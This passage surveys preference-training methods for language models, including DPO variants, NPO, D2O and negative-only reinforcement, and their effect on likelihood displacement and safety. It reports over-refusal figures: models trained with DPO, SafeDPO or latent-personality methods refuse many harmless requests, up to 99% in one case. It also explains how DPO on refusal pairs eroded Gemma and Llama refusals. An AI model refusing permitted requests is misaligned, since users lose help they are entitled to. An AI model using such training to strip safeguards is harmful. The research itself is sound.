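Razin and colleagues then tested whether displacement could undo safety training. They had the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2B and Llama 3 8B each write two responses to every unsafe prompt in a public collection. If only one response was a refusal, they marked it as the better one. Otherwise, a reward model chose between the two. They then trained each model with DPO on its own pairs.

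The models already refused most of the prompts, so in more than 70% of the pairs both responses were refusals. Training a model to prefer one refusal to another made it refuse less. On the training prompts, Gemma's refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8% and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%. The rates fell by similar amounts on prompts not used in training. Nothing in the data rewarded helpfulness, so a trade-off between safety and helpfulness does not explain the drop.

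The pairs were on-policy, at least when training began, so sampling from the model does not prevent displacement. The kind of pair mattered. Pairs of two refusals and pairs of two harmful answers had high similarity scores, and training on either kind alone lowered refusal rates. Pairs of one refusal and one harmful answer usually had lower scores.

To fix this, Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores, and DPO then raised refusal rates instead of lowering them. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but refusal rates fell again when they kept more. Adding an SFT term for the chosen responses to the loss also prevented the fall, though it raised refusal rates less than filtering did.

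### Should the two responses be alike?

These results seem to conflict with the case for revision pairs. CLAIR's light edits keep the two responses alike, whereas Razin and colleagues recommend pairing clearly distinct responses. The results also seem to conflict with Hamdan and Yuret's finding that nearly correct answers taught a model more than absurd ones. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) builds on that finding by training a separate model to write wrong answers with plausible reasoning.

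Two responses can have similar wording without having a high CHES score, which resolves part of the conflict. An earlier paper had attributed displacement to pairs that differ by only a few edits. When Razin and colleagues sorted pairs by edit distance instead of CHES score, the chosen responses became more likely in almost every group, and the groups with the most similar wording did not show the expected fall in likelihood.

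The DPO loss suggests why a small edit can be safe. Suppose the draft is "Spray on the bleach, then add vinegar" and the revision is "Spray on the bleach, then add water". The two responses are identical up to the last word, so the log-probabilities of those shared tokens cancel when DPO subtracts one response's log-probability from the other's. The loss therefore acts only on the choice between "vinegar" and "water". If the edit comes earlier, the words after it have different contexts, so their log-probabilities cancel only partly. The outcome then depends on how differently the model represents the two versions.

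Hamdan and Yuret trained both of their adapters by imitation. Unlike DPO, this method has no negative gradient to push down the probability of near misses. Near misses may be both more informative and riskier to train against.

The CLAIR results fit this reading. The revision pairs helped far more with APO-zero than with DPO, and APO-zero has a separate term for the chosen response that works against displacement. But D'Oosterlinck and colleagues changed the whole loss, so other differences could explain the gap.

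A developer can still pair responses that are alike in topic, length and style, provided they differ in the behaviour being taught. For example, the developer can edit a dangerous answer into a safe one. Rewording a refusal that was already fine creates the kind of pair that made Llama comply with requests instead of refusing them.

### Limiting the push on the rejected response

Other remedies change the loss instead of filtering the data. *Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) explains why the rejected response tends to dominate the loss. Suppose the chosen response has a probability of 0.4 and the rejected one 0.1. Raising the chosen response to 1 widens the gap between their log-probabilities by 0.92. Cutting the rejected one to 0.01 widens it by 2.30, and cutting it further widens the gap without limit. Training can therefore keep reducing the loss without making the chosen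 response any more likely.

Their method, Bounded-DPO, replaces the rejected response's current probability in the loss with a mixture:

λ × π(y_l | x) + (1 − λ) × π_ref(y_l | x)

With λ at 0.5, the mixture cannot fall below half of its starting value, so lowering the rejected response's probability can widen the gap by at most 0.69. The chosen response then provably keeps at least half of its original probability, as long as every training step lowers the loss. The proof covers a single pair, but a real dataset has thousands of pairs that affect the same weights.

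Mouiche and Bahi instead weaken the push on a rejected response once it has become improbable. They multiply its log-ratio by a gate

g = σ( 50 × (s − 0.10) )

where s is the geometric mean of the response's token probabilities. The gate is 0.99 when s is 0.2, 0.5 when s is 0.1, and 0.02 when s is 0.02. The table shows how much the log-probabilities changed in the Pythia model. Two older methods appear for comparison: IPO, which aims for a gap of fixed size, and Cal-DPO, which aims for fixed values of the reward implied by the log-ratio.

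| Method | Gap between chosen and rejected | Chosen responses | Unrelated responses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DPO | +14.5 | −11.9 | −27.6 |
| SFT on both, then DPO | +8.9 | −12.2 | −20.3 |
| IPO | +8.5 | −1.0 | −7.8 |
| Cal-DPO | +7.8 | +1.0 | −3.0 |
| DPO with the gate | +8.5 | +1.2 | −1.4 |

DPO has the widest gap and the most damage. A fall of 11.9 in log-probability means a chosen response has become about 150,000 times less likely. The gate reverses this, but so does Cal-DPO without a gate. None of these figures measures whether the model's answers are safe.

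### Anchoring the chosen response

Another group of remedies tries to keep the chosen response's probability from falling. The simplest adds the SFT loss to the DPO loss with some weight α. Cho and colleagues point out that α is hard to set. With the common values β = 0.1 and α = 1, the SFT term pushes the chosen response up at least ten times as hard as the DPO term does, and the ratio grows as the DPO term's push weakens. With α at 0.1 or below, in their example, the loss behaves much like ordinary DPO. DPOP, an alternative, adds a penalty only when the chosen response falls below its starting probability. Cho and colleagues object that the model can still lower this loss by driving the rejected response's probability towards zero.

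In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) trace the problem to the penalty for moving away from the reference model. Let t be a response's current probability divided by its original one. The KL penalty in DPO's derivation adds up t × log t over all responses, weighted by their original probabilities. They prove that the DPO loss is the same if the penalty counts only the responses in the dataset. For one of those responses, t × log t is lowest when t is about 0.37, so nothing in that version of the optimization problem opposes a fall to 37% of the original probability.

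Their replacement penalty, (log t)² / 2, is lowest when t is 1. The resulting loss, called SquaredPO, gives each response its own β, equal to the usual β divided by t. If a chosen response loses half its probability, its β doubles and the penalty strengthens. For Llama 3 8B trained to summarise Reddit posts, they report less displacement than with DPO and competitive quality.

Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026), in *Suan*, anchor both responses and test the result on safety. Their loss adds a penalty that grows as either response's log-ratio a(y) moves away from zero:

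β × [ log cosh( a(y_w) / 2 ) + log cosh( a(y_l) / 2 ) ]

where cosh is a U-shaped function with its minimum at zero. They ran SFT and then preference training on base models from eight families. DPO and SafeDPO, a variant that uses safety labels to reverse or drop pairs, gave the most harmless models. But these models also refused more harmless requests and wrote worse answers, and in a test on Gemma 2 the preferred responses became much less likely. Suan came close to DPO on safety without these costs. The comparison favours Suan somewhat, since Cherednichenko and Klypa tuned its settings and ran the other methods with their published defaults.

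DPO made these models refuse too often but made Razin and colleagues' models refuse too rarely, so we can't tell which way a model's behaviour will change just from a drop in the probability of the chosen response.

### Keeping the pair's total constant

Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, add a penalty that keeps the combined probability of the two responses near its starting value:

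λ × ( log[ (π(y_w) + π(y_l)) / (π_ref(y_w) + π_ref(y_l)) ] )²

with each probability adjusted for the length of the response. What the rejected response loses should then go to the chosen one instead of to text outside the pair. In the three-answer example, the good answer and the rejected claim start with 30% between them. If the penalty held perfectly, the good answer could rise to almost 30%, but the harmful answer would stay at 70%. The method can stop training from making unseen bad outputs more likely, but it gives up the chance to make them less likely.

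Im and colleagues also found that displacement comes mostly from a few tokens. In Llama 3.1 8B after DPO, most tokens' log-probabilities had changed by less than 2.5, but the log-probability of the most affected token in a response had typically fallen by about 10, making that token about 22,000 times less likely. One such token can make the whole response improbable. This helps explain why models often write better after DPO even though the chosen responses have become less likely. It also suggests that a fall in a response's total probability is a poor measure of harm without checking what the model writes instead.

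### Training on bad outputs alone

All these remedies assume that each bad output comes with a better one. If there is no better one, the developer can only push the bad output down. Gradient ascent does this by reversing the sign of the SFT loss:

gradient ascent loss = E[ log π(bad output | prompt) ]

This loss has no minimum, because a probability can always get closer to zero. Each step lowers the score of a token with probability p by an amount proportional to 1 − p. The push is therefore strongest when p is close to zero, which is also when squeezing is worst.

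Unlikelihood training, with its loss of −log(1 − p), pushes in the same direction as gradient ascent but in proportion to p. The push weakens as a token becomes less likely, so it causes less squeezing. But most words in a bad answer are harmless, and a word like "the" may have a probability of 0.95 in its context. Unlikelihood training pushes that word down about 19 times as hard as gradient ascent does, so applying it to every token of a bad answer can damage ordinary grammar. CUT avoided much of this damage by penalising only the tokens identified from a criticism.

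In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) tested gradient ascent for unlearning, which aims to make a model behave as if it had never seen certain training data. Their model had learned the biographies of 200 invented authors and had to forget some of them. Gradient ascent briefly brought it closer to that aim, but then its performance on everything else dropped to zero and it wrote gibberish.

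Their method, negative preference optimization (NPO), is DPO with the chosen response removed:

NPO loss = (2 / β) × E[ log( 1 + ρ^β ) ], with ρ = π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)

NPO's gradient is the gradient ascent gradient multiplied by 2ρ^β / (1 + ρ^β), where ρ is the bad output's current probability divided by its starting probability. This weight is 1 at the start, so the two methods begin identically. With β at 0.1, the weight falls to 0.77 when the bad output is 100 times less likely than at the start, and to 0.18 when it is ten billion times less likely. An output becomes ten billion times less likely if ten of its tokens each become ten times less likely. *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (2025) attributes NPO's stability to its loss having a lower limit, which the gradient ascent loss lacks.

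Zhang and colleagues prove that, in a simplified setting, NPO moves towards collapse exponentially more slowly than gradient ascent, though it does not rule collapse out. Their best results on the biographies came from combining NPO with the SFT loss on the data to be kept, so they depended partly on training on good outputs. This combination was the first method to give reasonable results when the model had to forget at least half of the data.

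### D2O

Duan, Yi and colleagues (2024) apply the idea to harmful answers in *Negating Negatives*. They argue that people can spot a harmful answer more reliably than they can write or choose a good one. They found that the chosen responses in a widely used Anthropic dataset were only slightly less harmful than the rejected ones, and that a worrying share of the chosen responses were toxic, which DPO would teach a model to produce too.

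Their method, D2O, needs people to label only bad answers. For each bad answer y_l, the model writes K answers of its own, y₁ to y_K, and these take the place of the chosen response:

D2O loss = −E[ log σ( (β / K) × Σ log[ π(yᵢ) / π₁(yᵢ) ] − α × log[ π(y_l) / π₂(y_l) ] ) ]

Here π₁ is a more harmful reference model, such as the original model, and π₂ is a more helpful one, such as the version from the previous round of training. The constant α sets how strongly training pushes the model away from the harmful answer. The model's own answers keep its writing fluent and useful during this training. Some of these answers may also be harmful, but averaging over K of them limits the effect of any one. To reduce the risk further, Duan and colleagues include moral guidance in the instructions used for sampling.

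D2O reportedly produced less harmful answers than other recent methods, with comparable quality. Half of its loss raises the probability of the model's own answers, which are assumed to be acceptable, so this isn't quite training on bad outputs alone. SPIN is based on the opposite assumption and rejects all of the model's own answers. Which assumption is more reasonable depends on whether the model's answers are already better than the text they are compared with.

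### Penalising only wrong answers in mathematics

The strongest result for negative examples alone comes from Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*. They had Qwen2.5-Math-7B write eight answers to each of 7,500 mathematics problems, and a program marked each answer right or wrong. They trained one version of the model only on its right answers, with a reward of 1, and another only on its wrong answers, with a reward of −1. They compared these versions with models trained using GRPO and PPO, two standard reinforcement learning methods that learn from both right and wrong answers.

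They measured pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k answers is correct. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while pass@256 shows whether the model can still find a solution in 256 attempts.

| Training | MATH, pass@1 | MATH, pass@256 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@256 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Right answers only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
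| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| Both, with right answers at a tenth of the weight | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

On MATH, the model trained only on its mistakes scored within a point of the full methods at pass@1 and beat them at pass@256. Training only on right answers reduced pass@256 by almost six points, because the model's outputs narrowed to a few solutions. Xiong and colleagues saw the same loss of variety with RAFT. The AIME results show the same pattern, but they cover only 30 problems, so the lead of 53.3 over 46.7 is a difference of two problems.

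A second model, Qwen3-4B, can either reason at length before answering or answer directly. Zhu and colleagues trained it in its direct mode. Penalising its wrong answers raised its MATH pass@1 score to 94.0, close to the 94.5 it scored when reasoning at length, while training on right answers gave no improvement. Penalising mistakes was enough to bring out an ability the model already had.

The wrong answers were sampled from the model throughout training, which prevents the runaway push of gradient ascent. A token with probability p appears in about that share of samples, and each time, training pushes its score down by 1 − p. The average push is therefore p × (1 − p), which matches the formula Zhu and colleagues derive.

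| Token's probability | Gradient ascent on fixed text | Unlikelihood training | Penalty on fresh samples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The values in the last column are small at both ends, so training has little effect on words to which the model already gives a high probability, mostly grammar and common phrasing, or on mistakes it has nearly stopped making. A problem that the model solves every time contributes nothing further to training.

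The model also needed some chance of answering correctly. Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 63% of the MATH problems on its first attempt, so the probability taken from a wrong answer often went to a right one. On harder problems the most likely answer was usually wrong, but because training sampled answers from the model, that answer was also the most likely to be penalized. In the last row of the three-answer table, this raises the good answer from 20% to 28%, although training never used it as a target.

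Zhu and colleagues recommend their weighted method for models with strong prior ability, such as the Qwen models. The same condition would apply to safety. If a model's alternatives to a harmful answer are mostly other harmful answers, penalising that answer will make the others more likely until the model samples them and training penalises them too. The method also needs a judge that can detect harmful answers. A program can check the answer to a mathematics problem, but no check for dangerous advice is as reliable.

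### Disagreeing with bad statements

A dataset of undesirable statements can still train a model towards desired outputs. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (Merzouk, Smyth and colleagues, 2026) uses 66 short statements based on personality questionnaires. By default, all of them are undesirable, such as "I insult people". Each statement is part of the prompt, and training raises the probability of the response "I do not agree with this statement", which is a desired output, like a refusal of a harmful request.

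The method, Latent Personality Alignment, makes the task harder by changing the model's internal activations while it answers. At each step, an automated search looks for a small change that would make the model agree with the statement. Training then adjusts the weights so that the model disagrees despite the change. Agreement, the bad output, is used only as the search's goal.

After 30 training steps on data with no harmful requests, Qwen3-8B gave harmful answers to almost none of the direct requests or jailbreaks in a standard test. The usual form of this training uses about 75 times as many examples and includes harmful prompts. It was somewhat less effective on Qwen3-8B and slightly better against some attacks on Llama 3 8B.

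After training on targets that all express disagreement, the model became somewhat more contrary in general. Merzouk and colleagues report that it refused 66% of a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous, compared with 53% before training and 99% after the usual form of training.
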